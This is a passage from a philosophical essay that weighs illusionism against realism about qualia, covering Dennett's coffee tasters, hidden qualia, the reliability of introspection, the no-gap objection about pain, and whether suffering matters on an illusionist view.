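Dennett uses the tasters and some related examples against each of the four features traditionally attributed to qualia. If Chase needs a laboratory to find out whether his qualia have changed, they are not directly apprehensible in the way philosophers supposed. This is convincing about change, but a realist can still say that Chase knows directly how the coffee tastes now. Dennett replies that there is little point in claiming this knowledge if it implies nothing about whether Chase or Sanborn is right. He borrows a joke from Wittgenstein about a man who puts his hand on top of his head to prove that he knows how tall he is. The joke is a little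 unfair, because a realist who says only that the coffee tastes some way isn't trying to measure anything.

The argument against intrinsic qualities begins with Chase's wife, who tells him that by adding the dislike he has changed the experience. Experienced beer drinkers often similarly say that if beer still tasted the way their first sip did, they would never have gone on drinking it. If they are right, the taste depends partly on the drinker's reaction and so isn't intrinsic. Chase can tell by introspection whether the taste has changed only if "the taste" includes his reactions, in which case it has changed but isn't intrinsic. Dennett thinks most people have never decided whether they mean to include their reactions. He imagines taking a pill that promises to keep the taste of cauliflower exactly the same but make him like it. Afterwards he eats cauliflower happily but has no idea whether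 the pill changed the taste or only his attitude to it.

This dilemma is the best part of Dennett's case, because it doesn't depend on any general view about what can be known. One way out is to deny that the two options exclude each other. The philosopher T. L. S. Sprigge held that a quality can have its own inherent nature and still be necessarily tied to certain kinds of behaviour. Dennett answered in *Living on the Edge* (1993), a reply to critics, that every argument for qualia in the literature assumes the opposite. Sprigge's view is coherent enough, but a realist who adopts it can no longer appeal to zombies, since a zombie has all of a person's behaviour without any of the qualities.

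Dennett grants that experiences are hard to describe but denies that they are ineffable. Someone who has read in a bird guide that the osprey's cry is a series of short, sharp whistles will still learn a lot from first hearing it, because hearing picks up far more detail than the description contains. He compares this to a spy trick in which two agents each carry half of a torn Jello box. Nobody could describe the torn edge well enough for a forger to copy it, but the other half fits it perfectly. Practice can also make an experience easier to describe. The open bottom string of a guitar seems to make one simple sound. If you pluck it while touching it lightly at the octave, which brings out a higher note, and then pluck it open again, you can hear that higher note in the original sound. A realist can accept all this and still doubt that a list of the parts would tell a deaf person what any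 of them sounds like.

Dennett also thinks that qualia are private only in the sense that people's senses differ. Phenol-thio-urea tastes very bitter to about three-quarters of people and is tasteless to the rest, and a simple test can show who reacts to it. Realists and illusionists disagree about whether there is a further question about how the bitterness feels to the people who taste it.

### From no way of telling to no fact

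Dennett has argued that nobody may be able to find out whether sugar tastes sweet or salty to Chase after the surgery. To conclude that there is no fact of the matter, he needs the further premise that two descriptions can't state different facts if no possible evidence could distinguish them. This premise is a form of verificationism, and Dennett says that his thought experiments intensify the "verificationist" argument against qualia.

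Realists have good reason to reject the premise. Nobody will ever know how many swallows flew over Rome on the day Caesar died, but there was a definite number. Dennett could reply that somebody might have counted the swallows, whereas nobody could ever compare Chase's two tastes. But Chase tasted the coffee both times. If it tasted some way to him six years ago and tastes some way to him now, the two tastes are either alike or different, however badly he remembers the first.

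Dennett expects readers to demand a right answer, and he responds with a real experiment. People who wear spectacles that turn everything upside down adapt within days. Either their visual field has turned the right way up again, it seems, or the rest of their minds has adjusted to an upside-down one. Dennett thinks it would be naive to insist on an answer, because a visual field has no right way up apart from how the person reacts to it. He is probably right about the spectacles. But being upside down is a relation to something else, and saltiness doesn't seem to be, so the example shows only that some questions about experience may lack answers. Ross (2010), in *Quining Qualia Quine's Way*, writes that Dennett largely persuaded him that qualia don't exist, but admits that he can't quite point to an "unequivocally sound and valid argument". That seems a fair assessment of the inference that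 qualia don't exist because the tasters can't tell what has changed.

### Qualia that introspection cannot reach

Realists who reject verificationism still have to accept that people may be unable to find out important facts about their own experience. In *Hidden Qualia*, Shiller goes further, arguing that people may have experiences that introspection misses entirely. He defines qualia by examples, such as the felt character of redness, pain and déjà vu, without requiring Dennett's four features. He also assumes that having a quale never consists in believing that one has it. A quale is hidden if introspecting wouldn't lead its owner to form or change any belief about it. It would still be part of what it is like to be that person, and it could be as vivid as any other. Chase's problem is milder, because he can introspect today's taste and only the change is hidden.

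Shiller begins by noting that during an absorbing lecture, you may hear the hum of an air conditioner without forming any belief about the experience until you turn your attention to it. Other experiences might be harder to notice, and he argues that it would be arbitrary to accept that noticing can be extremely difficult but deny that it can be impossible. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because an experience that is extremely hard to notice can still be noticed, so impossibility is more than a further degree of difficulty. He has a better argument from animals, which is that if mice feel pain but can't form beliefs about their own experiences, then hidden qualia already exist.

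He then argues that humans probably have some too. People can't see ultraviolet light because their ancestors had no need to, and there is no reason to expect evolution to have made introspection any more complete than eyesight. Shiller suggests five kinds of experience that it might miss:

- experiences in the cerebellum, which contains about half of the brain's neurons but has few connections to the areas that form beliefs
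- duplicate experiences, one from each half of the brain
- a kind of static from neurons that fire at random
- experiences in deep sleep
- a constant background that never varies enough to be worth noticing

None of these is especially likely, but Shiller thinks it fairly probable that at least one exists. If each had an independent chance of one in five, for example, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. However, the chances are not independent. According to notes published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Dr. Derek Shiller* (2017), Shiller accepts that hidden qualia might be impossible if experience requires the brain to connect what it perceives to a model of itself. If so, all five kinds might not exist for the same reason.

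It is also unclear whose experiences these would be. Bayne argues in *Introspective Insecurity* that if a creature can introspect, a state it could never single out from its other experiences wouldn't be anything to that creature. At best, the state would belong to some part of its brain. Shiller insists that hidden qualia would belong to the person and not to a second subject inside the same skull, but it is hard to see what evidence could decide this.

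Many people believe that qualia are real, that they are distinct from beliefs about them, and that they can't escape introspection. Shiller argues that these ideas are in tension and that it is reasonable to give up one of them to save the others. A realist who gives up the third idea can't appeal to acquaintance to rule out hidden qualia. Shiller illustrates this with a grid of grey dots. Somebody who glances at the grid isn't justified in believing that a particular shade is missing until they have looked for it, even though the whole grid is in view. Realists can probably accept this, since their case rests on the qualia people do notice. Hidden qualia would mean that introspection leaves something out, whereas illusionists need it to add something that isn't there.

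### How far to trust introspection

Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people make gross mistakes about their present experience, even when they are calm and thinking carefully. When his wife tells him that he seems angry about doing the dishes, he looks inward and finds no anger. He is usually wrong, because she reads his face better than he introspects. Experts are no more reliable about the experience of thinking. In 2002 a group of philosophers of mind spent most of a week of a seminar on whether thinking has a felt character of its own, beyond images, inner speech and emotions. At the end, 17 said that it does and eight disagreed. Unless the two groups have very different minds, one of them was wrong about something as common as thinking.

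Schwitzgebel grants that it is hard to be wrong about a vivid pain or the look of a bright red object nearby. He suspects that people are overconfident about the rest of their experience because nobody shows them their mistakes. One could reply, as with the card at the edge of vision, that each judgement is true when the person makes it. Schwitzgebel finds it awkward to say that people know their present experience so well yet fail to notice how it has changed. The combination is quite plausible for Chase, since six years is a long time to remember a taste. It is much less plausible for someone who changes their mind within a few minutes.

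Bayne agrees that some experiences are elusive but denies that this discredits introspection in general. He distinguishes picking out an experience from categorising it, just as someone can spot something in the sky without knowing it is a bird. Many of Schwitzgebel's puzzles concern categories. Boredom, anxiety and irritation may blend into one another, in which case a person who can't choose between the labels may still be introspecting well. The philosophers at the seminar may have meant different things by "felt character". Bayne's view of the card test is close to that of jacktlab's realist reader, who holds that introspection corrects a mistaken general belief about vision.

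Bayne suggests that introspection is most secure when a judgement about the world supports it. Someone who judges that they are experiencing a red tomato is usually also inclined to judge that there is a red tomato in front of them, and can check one judgement against the other. Someone describing a mental image has no such check. By this standard, Chase's claim that the coffee tastes bitter to him today is well supported, but his claim that it has tasted the same for six years is poorly supported.

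Bayne is right that the hard cases don't justify distrusting the easy ones. But this helps realists less than they might hope, because the belief that qualia are intrinsic and private is a way of categorising experience, and no judgement about tomatoes or coffee supports it. Bayne also says that introspection is clearly not a source of information about the functional role of consciousness. Still, someone can be pessimistic about introspection without being an illusionist. According to Closer to Truth, Schwitzgebel thinks that experience is real and that people know surprisingly little about its structure.

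### How to catch an introspective error

If introspection is reliable about some things and not others, researchers need a way to tell which. Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, discusses two reasons to think they can't have one. Scientists relied on introspection to learn which behaviour goes with consciousness, so it may seem odd to let behaviour overrule introspection. And when a person's report conflicts with their behaviour, siding with either may be arbitrary, like choosing between two equally reliable friends who disagree about whether it is raining.

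Mckilliam answers both worries with the natural kind method. Researchers start by trusting introspective reports provisionally, then look for behaviour and brain processes that accompany the reports so regularly that a single underlying mechanism is the best explanation. When a report later conflicts with the other signs, they ask which explanation best fits all the evidence. People came to trust thermometers in a similar way, at first because the readings agreed with sensations of hot and cold. But if two buckets of water give the same reading, one feels warmer, and nobody can find a fault in the thermometer, it is sensible to conclude that the sensation is misleading.

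Mental imagery provides an example. Some people, known as aphantasics, say they have no mental images. When one eye sees a red grid and the other a green one, people see the two colours alternately, and most are more likely to see green first if they have just imagined it. Keogh and Pearson found in 2018 that this effect was almost absent in aphantasics. Later studies found that frightening stories make aphantasics sweat less than other people, and that their pupils don't respond to the brightness of things they try to imagine. Not all the evidence fits, since people with weak imagery showed the usual pattern when asked to rotate shapes in their minds. But if somebody reported vivid images and showed none of these effects, and researchers had ruled out a fault in the experiments, the best explanation would be that the person was mistaken about their imagery.

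Someone who reported no images but showed all the effects would be harder to interpret. They might be wrong, or have unconscious imagery. Mckilliam proposes looking for a distinct group of people who have only unconscious imagery, with their own pattern of brain activity or performance. If a thorough search found no such group, error would be the better explanation. Researchers don't yet have the evidence to decide between the two.

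The same method could help with Chase and Sanborn. Researchers could compare them with people with known taste bud damage and with trained tasters, and see which group each man resembles. It might even help with Chase after the surgery. If reports of taste in ordinary people consistently followed activity that comes after the comparison with memory, that would be some reason to think sugar tastes sweet to him again. Dennett's claim that physiology could never settle this therefore seems too strong, unless settling it requires certainty. But an illusionist could use the same evidence, and would take it to show which functional state people mean when they talk about taste.

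## A pain that only seems to hurt

Chase can be wrong about how his coffee tasted six years ago, but it is much harder to believe that someone could be wrong about whether they are in pain now. If it seems to you that you are in pain, then surely you are. Many realists think this refutes illusionism, because illusionists say that felt qualities only seem to exist.

Philosophers have looked for a case in which someone seems to be in pain but isn't. In a story from Christopher Hill that Beghetto discusses, a friend tells a blindfolded freshman that a knife is about to touch his skin, but touches him with an icicle, and the freshman screams. Pereboom suggests that he may have felt cold and misrepresented the feeling as pain. But fear might have caused a moment of real pain, or he might have screamed at the thought of the knife before forming any view about his sensations. Even if he did mistake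 cold for pain, he still felt cold, so a realist can say that he confused one felt quality with another. Pereboom claims only that one can read the story as a mistake of introspection, which is fair. Strong illusionists need a much more radical mistake, in which people take their pains to have a felt quality that does not exist.

### Heat, a pinch and hypnosis

Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, gives the classic reason for thinking that nobody could make such a mistake. He compares pain with heat, which physicists discovered to be the motion of molecules. People pick out heat by the sensation it produces in them. Something else could have produced the same sensation, so a person could have all their current evidence of heat when no heat was present. Kripke thinks pain is different because people pick it out by how it feels, not by some further sensation it causes. With mental phenomena,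 he writes, "there is no 'appearance' beyond the mental phenomenon itself", so anyone who has all the evidence of being in pain is in pain.

Kripke was arguing against the theory that pain is identical to a physical state, such as the stimulation of certain nerve fibres. If the two are identical, neither can exist without the other. Yet it seems that God could have created the stimulated fibres and still needed to make the stimulation hurt. Heat is different, because God would not have had to add anything to moving molecules to make them hot. Kripke didn't claim to have ruled out every reply. Realists have since used his remark about appearance against illusionists, who deny that pain has a felt quality at all.

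Searle (1995), in *The Mystery of Consciousness*, asks readers to pinch the skin of their left forearm. Nerve signals travel up the spine to the brain, and within a few hundred milliseconds the pinch hurts. The reader also becomes disposed to report a mild pinch if asked. Searle says the pain is the feeling, rather than the signals that cause it or the disposition it causes. He regards these feelings as the data a theory of consciousness must explain, and accuses Dennett of denying the data. In a 1997 book that Frankish quotes, Searle adds that for consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality". Dennett replied to the review in The New York Review of Books that consciousness will remain a mystery until somebody finds a "dead obvious intuition" about it and shows the intuition to be false.

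In *A hundred years of consciousness*, Strawson (2019) imagines that a hypnotist makes you feel pain. He argues that the pain is real even though your body is unharmed, because "truly to seem to feel pain just is to be in pain". If a hypnotist convinces you that you have been shot in the stomach and you double up on the floor, other people have a moral reason to end the hypnosis. Strawson concludes that experience can't be an illusion, because any illusion of experience would itself be an experience.

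The premise behind these arguments, which Beghetto calls No-Gap, is that the appearance of a phenomenal property is indistinguishable from its reality. Realists usually mean that the two are identical.

### Two senses of "seems"

If a bowl of soup seems salty to you, this may mean that it tastes salty as you eat it. But if the soup seems to be yesterday's, you are only inclined to judge that it is, perhaps because you saw it in the fridge, and it need not taste any different from fresh soup. In the felt sense, something seems a certain way if there is a felt appearance of its being that way. In the judgement sense, it seems a certain way if a person represents it as being that way or is inclined to judge that it is. Beghetto refers readers to Roderick Chisholm's 1957 work for the distinction.

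The objection to illusionism is easier to assess in steps:

1. It seems to people that their pains have a felt quality.
2. If it seems to someone that their pain has a felt quality, then it has one.
3. So some pains have a felt quality, and strong illusionism is false.

If "seems" has the felt sense throughout, step 2 must be true. A felt appearance of hurting is already a felt quality, so anyone who accepts the appearance but denies the quality contradicts themselves, and the objection succeeds against them. But illusionists reject step 1 in this sense because they don't think pains have felt appearances.

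If "seems" has the judgement sense, illusionists accept step 1 and even insist on it, since it describes the illusion they want to explain. But step 2 then says that nobody could represent a pain as having a felt quality unless it had one, which illusionists deny. Realists may be right about step 2, but they need a further argument for it. If they use the felt sense in one step and the judgement sense in the other, the conclusion no longer follows.

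Strawson's hypnosis case shows that pain can occur without bodily damage. Illusionists can agree that the person on the floor is in pain and that someone should help. Pain in the functional sense doesn't require a wound, and this person has the distress, the fixed attention and the desperate wish for the pain to stop. Illusionists want to separate pain from a supposed extra quality of pain. The case doesn't test whether that is possible, so it doesn't supply the further argument.

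In a 2018 exchange, Dennett denied ever saying that conscious experience seems to exist but doesn't. He said the illusion is only that people are directly acquainted with special properties of their experience. Strawson replied that Dennett had accepted in 1991 that people really seem to have qualia, but by 2007 was saying that there are no "real seemings" at all. In the 2007 paper, Dennett said that people's judgements are about qualia in the way novels are about their characters. John Updike's Rabbit Angstrom seems like a real person, but there is no such man. This is better understood as a clarification than as the retreat Strawson describes, because an illusionist has to reject seemings that are felt but can accept seemings that are judgements.

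Frankish credits another version of the objection to remarks by the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin. If you doubt that there is a green patch in front of you, you can say instead that there seems to be one. It makes little sense to go further and say that there seems to seem to be one, so a report of how things seem is apparently as cautious as a report can be. Frankish agrees that other people can rarely correct a sincere report of this kind, but he thinks the speaker's authority may be like a storyteller's. Nobody can correct a novelist about the colour of the heroine's eyes, because the novelist invents the colour rather than observing it. The comparison fits idle mental images well but fits pain poorly, because a novelist can change the colour of the heroine's eyes at will and nobody can change a toothache that way.

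Frankish also accepts a weaker form of No-Gap: if introspection represents you as having a certain feeling, it makes no difference from your point of view whether the representation is accurate. This at least partly explains why people find the objection so convincing. The illusionist François Kammerer argues that a good theory must also explain why people resist illusionism much more strongly than they resist being told they are seeing an ordinary illusion. *Can you believe it?* (Kammerer 2018) calls this task the illusion meta-problem.

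Realists are likely to reply that a toothache is nothing like a belief about soup. Illusionists can agree, because the representations they have in mind needn't be beliefs and may be more like perceptions, which persist even when the person knows they are inaccurate. Each representation may also set off many bodily and emotional reactions. Illusionists disagree about how much the representations contain. Kammerer (2020), in *How Rich is the Illusion of Consciousness?*, distinguishes a "rich" illusion, in which the brain represents experience incorrectly, from a "sparse" one, in which it represents experience incompletely and people draw the wrong conclusions.

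### Does the illusion have to be felt?

Gregory's model of the Penrose triangle fools people because it gives them a visual experience of a triangle. If every illusion worked like this, an illusion of pain would have to hurt, and the hard problem would arise again for the felt quality of the illusion. Illusionists could call that quality an illusion too, but the second illusion would then need its own felt quality, and so on without end.

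The philosopher Raymond Tallis makes a related objection in *The Illusion of Illusionism* (2024). He argues that misrepresentation presupposes that something is present to a conscious subject. In his view, the reflection of a cloud in a puddle represents the cloud only when a conscious being looks at it. He objects to Dennett's comparison of consciousness with computer icons on the same grounds, because icons simplify the machine's workings for a conscious user, not for the computer itself.

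Frankish denies that a representation of a felt quality must itself have a felt quality. The word "hot" isn't hot, and a brain state that represents a pain as having a certain feel needn't have that feel either. What the state represents could depend on its role in the person's thinking. Suppose that damage to a tooth causes a brain state that leads the sufferer to judge that the pain has a simple inner quality, to find that quality impossible to describe, and to wonder how any brain could produce it. On this kind of account, the state represents a felt quality because it has these effects. Frankish also suggests that people may combine a general idea of an inner quality with an ability to recognise particular states of their own. They would then be like a gullible spectator at a séance who points at something real and wrongly calls it "that kind of ectoplasm".

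Frankish thinks that various unconscious systems in the brain respond to the representation by directing attention, forming beliefs and producing speech. Once they have all responded, the person has been taken in by the illusion, and no observer inside the head has to watch the representation as well.

Tallis would say that these systems represent nothing unless somebody is conscious of what they do. This seems wrong as a claim about representation in general. A honeybee's dance shows other bees where to find flowers, whether or not any bee is conscious. A cloud's reflection in a puddle is different because nothing uses it to find the cloud. But even if flowers can be represented without feeling, it isn't obvious that an unfelt representation could be as vivid as a toothache seems to be. Frankish admits that explaining the content of such representations is a major challenge, but he claims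 that illusionists already faced it and that the no-gap objection doesn't make it harder.

Pereboom offers another way to stop the regress. An illusionist can concede that people's introspective representations also appear to have felt qualities, but say that introspection misrepresents them too. Pereboom argues that this does not lead to an infinite series. One reason to agree is that people rarely introspect their own introspection, and certainly not endlessly. But the last representation must get its content without being felt, so Pereboom's answer seems to depend on Frankish's there.

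In *Why Qualia Aren't Like Unicorns* (2024), Clark argues that felt qualities are the format in which beliefs and other thoughts appear, rather than things people believe in, as a child might believe in unicorns. When you think silently that unicorns have horns, you may hear the words in your head or picture a horse. The unicorn doesn't exist, but you experience the thought through those sounds and colours. If illusionists reject these qualities, they must name some other format, and Clark can find none in experience.

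An illusionist could answer that patterns of neural activity carry the thought, and that people wouldn't expect to find such patterns by introspecting. Clark is right that hearing a word in one's head differs from applying a concept. But a system can process sounds without treating them as concepts, so the difference doesn't show that the sounds have the qualities illusionists deny.

### What acquaintance could make certain

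Searle claims that feelings are data. If he is right, illusionism is false, because a theory can't discard what it is supposed to explain. Frankish instead treats people's reports of felt qualities as the data, and reports can be mistaken. He argues that the qualities themselves can count as data only if people have access to them that rules out error, and that no causal process could provide such access because any causal process can go wrong.

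Acquaintance, as Chalmers understands it, would provide such access. He holds that anyone who has a phenomenal property is automatically acquainted with it. No signal has to pass from a felt pain to the sufferer's awareness of it, so none can be garbled. Strawson similarly writes that "the having is the knowing". Dennett finds it strange that merely undergoing something should reveal its essential nature. He says that people with cancer know how their illness seems to them, but that this isn't the sort of knowledge to set against medical research. The comparison begs the question a little, because nobody thinks cancer consists in how it seems.

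Frankish's point that any representation of a felt quality can be false is one half of a dilemma. When a woman tells her dentist that her tooth hurts, what she says depends on a representation, so it isn't certain. If her acquaintance with the pain involves no representation, it may be certain, but it can't affect her thoughts or anything she tells the dentist. Frankish imagines a creature that has felt pains but no introspective representations of them. By Chalmers's definition, the creature is acquainted with its pains, but it couldn't believe that it had them, complain about them or do anything to relieve them.

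One realist answer is that a thought about pain can contain the felt quality itself, much as a sentence can quote a word. Chalmers and other philosophers have proposed something like this. If they are right, the woman couldn't have the thought without the quality. Frankish, borrowing from Rey, replies that putting a felt quality into a thought wouldn't make the thought about that quality, just as mixing iron filings into a representation wouldn't make it represent iron. The brain would need some mechanism to detect the quality and pass the information to the rest of the mind, and that mechanism could fail. This reply is persuasive about what the woman tells the dentist, since her words don't contain her pain. It is less clearly right about her thought, because philosophers don't agree on what determines what a thought is about.

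Other realists, including Matt Duncan and Anna Giustina, whom Beghetto discusses, say that acquaintance gives people knowledge of things rather than truths. Giustina gives the example of a person who has never tasted papaya and so lacks something their friend has, which they can get only by tasting one. She holds that people come to know such qualities by primitive introspection, which involves no concepts or judgements. She argues that such awareness must exist because people have to notice a new quality before they can form a concept of it. Illusionists can reply that the brain doesn't learn the concept from real qualities. Kammerer, for example, thinks that a built-in concept of experience would be enough to produce the illusion.

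Giustina may be right that tasting papaya gives a person something that descriptions leave out. But realists and illusionists disagree about the claim that experiences have phenomenal properties. If primitive introspection contains no claims, it can't by itself show which side is right. The person who has tasted papaya must still judge that they have encountered a phenomenal property, and that judgement could be false.

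A realist's best answer may be to give up certainty. Astronomers treat photographs as data without believing cameras are infallible. Similarly, a realist can say that the felt quality of a toothache is far better supported than any theory that would count against it. Giovanni Merlo, whom Beghetto also discusses, starts from the idea that an experience immediately justifies the matching belief. Such justification normally lapses when there is good reason to suspect an illusion, and illusionists think the difficulty of fitting phenomenal properties into science is such a reason. A realist who disagrees has to weigh that difficulty against the strength of the impression.

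Frankish also objects that acquaintance gives people no direct awareness of their reactions. If experienced beer drinkers are right that liking beer changes its taste, acquaintance theorists must either deny this or accept that what an experience is like can differ from what people think it is like. He also doubts that a physical organism could be acquainted with anything except by representing it, and suspects that the theory assumes a subject who exists before any of the brain's representations. Strawson would reject this last objection because he thinks that experiences are physical processes, and that people know too little about the nature of physical things to say that such processes could not be directly known.

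### Beghetto's dilemma

Beghetto sums up the dispute as a realist claim that if No-Gap is true, illusionism is impossible, and an illusionist claim that if illusionism is possible, No-Gap is false. Beghetto treats these as rival claims, but they are logically equivalent, so both sides can accept both. They disagree about where to begin, because the realist starts from No-Gap and rejects illusionism, while the illusionist starts from the possibility of illusionism and rejects No-Gap. Strawson admits that he is begging the question. He compares the claim that consciousness is only behaviour with the claim that it is only pizza, and says that when a theory is crazy enough, one has to assume it is false.

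Beghetto then asks whether Giustina's account could break the stalemate by making people infallible about their own experience. The freshman with the icicle is an obvious difficulty for this account, but Giustina could say that the freshman felt cold throughout and only misjudged the feeling. An illusionist would reply that this assumes a sharp line between feeling and judging, when the dispute is about whether introspection ever gives people anything except representations and judgements.

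The argument continues with a dilemma about the word "infallible". It may mean that people never actually make mistakes about their experience, although they could. An experience must then be distinct from the introspection of it, because otherwise the two could never fail to match. If they are distinct, No-Gap is false and illusionism is at least coherent. Alternatively, "infallible" may mean that mistakes are impossible in any circumstances. Beghetto argues that primitive introspection would then not count as knowledge, because a process can properly get something right only if it could also get something wrong.

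The second half of this dilemma is weak. A thought can be true even if nobody could think it falsely, as "I am thinking" shows. Realists can therefore claim that people are infallible in the stronger sense without making their knowledge empty. They still have to show that the claim is true, and Beghetto is right that they can't appeal to how obvious it seems, since illusionists predict that it will seem obvious. Being certain that one is thinking also tells one very little about what thinking is. Similarly, someone could be infallible about being in pain and still wrongly judge that pain is more than a functional state.

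The first half weakens realism less than it may appear to, because it leaves illusionism possible without showing that it is true. Beghetto says that illusionists have the advantage in a stalemate, because they only need to keep their view coherent while realists have to refute it. This relies on Dennett's claim that illusionism is the default theory. A realist who thinks that the felt quality of pain is as evident as anything could be will say that the burden of proof lies with illusionists. So the no-gap objection doesn't prove that illusionism is incoherent, but its failure isn't evidence for illusionism.

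### Does suffering still matter?

Even if illusionists can accept that people are in pain, they may not be able to explain why pain matters. Realists often think that pain is bad because of how it feels. If nothing has a felt quality, it may seem that nothing is bad in that way.

Kammerer takes this worry seriously despite being an illusionist himself. His main example, in *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, is a man called Piotr who wakes every night and spends an hour in the worst pain imaginable, unable to move or speak. He then falls asleep again, and in the morning he remembers nothing and his mind shows no trace of what happened. Most people would say these hours are very bad for Piotr because of what he feels, since the pain has no lasting effects. Kammerer thinks illusionists can agree that such suffering would be bad if it existed.

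Kammerer then describes Piotr's zombie twin, Zombie Piotr, whose nightly state has no felt quality. He accepts that this state is bad too. But Piotr's hour feels awful in addition to having the functional features that both men share, and Kammerer says it would be an "amazing coincidence" if the two hours were exactly equally bad. If illusionism is true, all human suffering is like Zombie Piotr's, and illusionists would probably have to revise some of their moral beliefs, such as their beliefs about how bad pain is or why conscious creatures matter more than others.

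Frankish replies by asking what people do when they imagine Piotr. He remembers the worst pain he has ever had, imagines it being worse, and adds the thought that it can't be described in functional terms. If illusionism is true, the pain he remembers was functional all along, and so is the pain he is imagining. When people imagine Zombie Piotr, they think of a few desires and judgements rather than a remembered pain, and these naturally seem less bad. But if they could imagine his state in full detail, Frankish says, they would be imagining the same state as before without the added thought, which would explain why both were equally bad.

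Kammerer could object that Piotr's pain is supposed to have a real felt quality, unlike the pain Frankish remembers. Frankish answers that Piotr could not detect the difference, because he and his zombie twin introspectively represent their pains in the same way. Frankish also tries to imagine the felt quality without the reactions. Piotr would have to be in agony while his heart beat calmly and his attention wandered. He would feel no fear, have no wish for relief, and not believe that he was in pain. Frankish can't imagine this, and he doesn't think it would be worse than having all the reactions without the quality.

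This is a good answer to the charge that illusionists must care less about suffering, because it addresses what follows if illusionism is true. It won't persuade a realist, who will say that without the felt quality there is nobody for whom the reactions are bad. Pain without the reactions may be hard to imagine, but that doesn't show that the reactions made it bad.

Severe pain seizes a person's attention, disrupts their thoughts, and makes them anxious, helpless and desperate for relief. Frankish thinks its badness lies in these reactions, which can be bad in themselves, and not just because of what they lead to, even though they are functional. In his view, people who say only that pain feels bad don't know what pain is made of. His account fits much of what people dread about pain, though a realist will object that desperation is bad partly because it, too, feels terrible.

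In his exchange with Strawson, Dennett likened fears about the moral effects of illusionism to the fear that society would collapse if people stopped believing in immortal souls. He is right that an unwelcome consequence wouldn't show that the theory is false. But Kammerer isn't using the consequence to refute illusionism, and he still thinks illusionism may require some moral revision. Leonard Dung gives a reply close to Frankish's when he defends illusionism against the charge that it makes animal consciousness doubtful. In *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, Kammerer (2024) replies to Dung that illusionists could restate the whole discussion in terms of quasi-phenomenal consciousness. They would then have to explain why states that introspection misrepresents in a certain way should give a creature any special moral importance.

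## The judgement that experience is not a functional state

In the 2026 exchange under jacktlab's post, one realist reader suggested that someone could accept every case of error and still believe in qualia if immediate experience is infallible and people go wrong only when they compare their experiences or reflect on them. Someone can solve two equations correctly without noticing that the answers are equal. Similarly, a person might experience each of two colours without error but misjudge whether they match.

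jacktlab answered that "my experience is not a functional state" is a higher-order judgement too. If judgements of that sort can be wrong, then so can this one, and jacktlab thinks that supposing it to be wrong is much the simplest explanation of the hard problem.

The answer is fair, but it does little to support jacktlab's position. "I am thinking" is also a higher-order judgement, and nobody can make it falsely. How likely a judgement is to be wrong depends on what a person has to know to get it right, and that varies a great deal among judgements about experience.

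### From noticing to classifying

Higher-order judgements are about the person's own mental state, such as how a mug looks to them, and not about the mug itself. Someone looking at the mug might do any of the following:

| What the person does or judges | What this takes besides the experience | Who can allow it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simply notices how the mug looks | Attention | Nobody, because there is no claim to be wrong about |
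| "I am having an experience" | A very general concept of experience | Illusionists, if "experience" means a state with phenomenal properties |
| "This shade matches that one" | A comparison of two experiences | Both sides |
| "This is private and ineffable" | A view about what other people could find out and what words could convey | Illusionists and many realists |
| "This is not a functional state" | An idea of what functional states are, and a reason to rule them out | Illusionists, and realists who think phenomenal properties are functional |

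The line between noticing and judging comes from Giustina and Kriegel's *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, which distinguishes introspecting your hunger from introspecting that you are hungry. If you introspect your hunger and it is mild, then you introspect your mild hunger. But you can introspect that you are hungry without introspecting that you are mildly hungry, because you may not have paid attention to how strong the hunger is. Only introspecting that you are hungry requires a concept of hunger and has a content that can be true or false. By this criterion, the last four rows of the table are higher-order judgements and the first is not a judgement.

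Giustina and Kriegel think that introspective mistakes come from applying the wrong concept to an experience, not from noticing the experience. A patient whose tooth is numb feels the dentist's drill and takes the sensation for a dull pain, but later realises that it was only pressure. The sensation need not have changed. They challenge critics to find a mistake that is more plausibly due to the noticing. H.S., the blind woman who insisted that she could see, may be such a case. If Macpherson is right that she had no visual experience, she had none to misclassify. But Giustina and Kriegel make their prediction only about normal adults, and H.S. had brain damage.

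They also suggest that noticing may be infallible. To support this, they assume without argument that every conscious experience represents itself, and that an experience is reddish because it represents itself as reddish. On this view, introspection only redirects attention. Someone absorbed in a sunset might give 80% of their attention to the sunset and 20% to their experience of seeing it, and when they introspect, the proportions reverse. Introspection can't get the reddishness wrong because the experience's representation of itself determines what it is like. This infallibility is much like a novelist's authority over the colour of the heroine's eyes, and illusionists could accept it.

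Several realists concede much about the lower rows of the table. One realist reader told jacktlab that realists don't claim to be infallible about whether experience is ineffable, only about whether they are having an experience. The same reader accepted that consciousness might turn out to be purely functional, but had seen no good reason to think so. Chalmers, in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (2003), counts many kinds of materialist as phenomenal realists, and some of these identify phenomenal properties with functional ones. On their view, the judgement in the last row is false, but people still have phenomenal properties.

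### Reasons to trust this particular judgement

Realists can admit that the judgement might be wrong and still think it well supported. Pointing out that someone who mistakes grey for red still has an experience doesn't help them, because jacktlab accepts that experience exists. The question is whether people have misjudged what kind of thing it is, as a sailor who mistakes a whale for an island is right that something is there but wrong about what it is.

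The reader with the equations argued, more interestingly, that although comparisons can go wrong, a person can tell whether an experience is qualitative without comparing it with anything, because that is an intrinsic matter. The reader wasn't sure how good this defence was, and it seems to fail for a reason the equations illustrate. Someone could understand both √8 and 2√2 without realising that they stand for the same number. In the same way, a person could know exactly how a toothache feels, understand a full description of its functional role, and fail to see that these are the same state. Judging that the toothache is not a functional state requires comparing the two, even if its felt quality is intrinsic.

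Another reader objected that what they point to when they say "red" is obviously not the same kind of thing as what they point to when they say "rhodopsin", a light-sensitive pigment in the eye. The example is slightly unfair, since functionalists don't identify the look of red with a pigment, but many people have the same intuition about brain processes of any kind. The intuition shows that people have two very different ways of thinking about something, but it can't show that there are two things, because people can also think about one planet, Venus, as the morning star and as the evening star.

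A reader who isn't a realist suggested two further replies that realists could make. The first was that saying what qualia are *not* doesn't classify them. This seems wrong, because saying that a mushroom isn't poisonous does classify it. The second was that people can identify functional states only by investigating the causes and effects of a whole system, whereas they recognise their experiences at once. But people recognised water at once for thousands of years before any chemist analysed it, and illusionists need only say that what people recognise at once is in fact a functional state. If it takes a long investigation to find out that a state is functional, then people are also poorly placed to find out by introspection alone that it isn't.

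### Whether an argument can replace introspection

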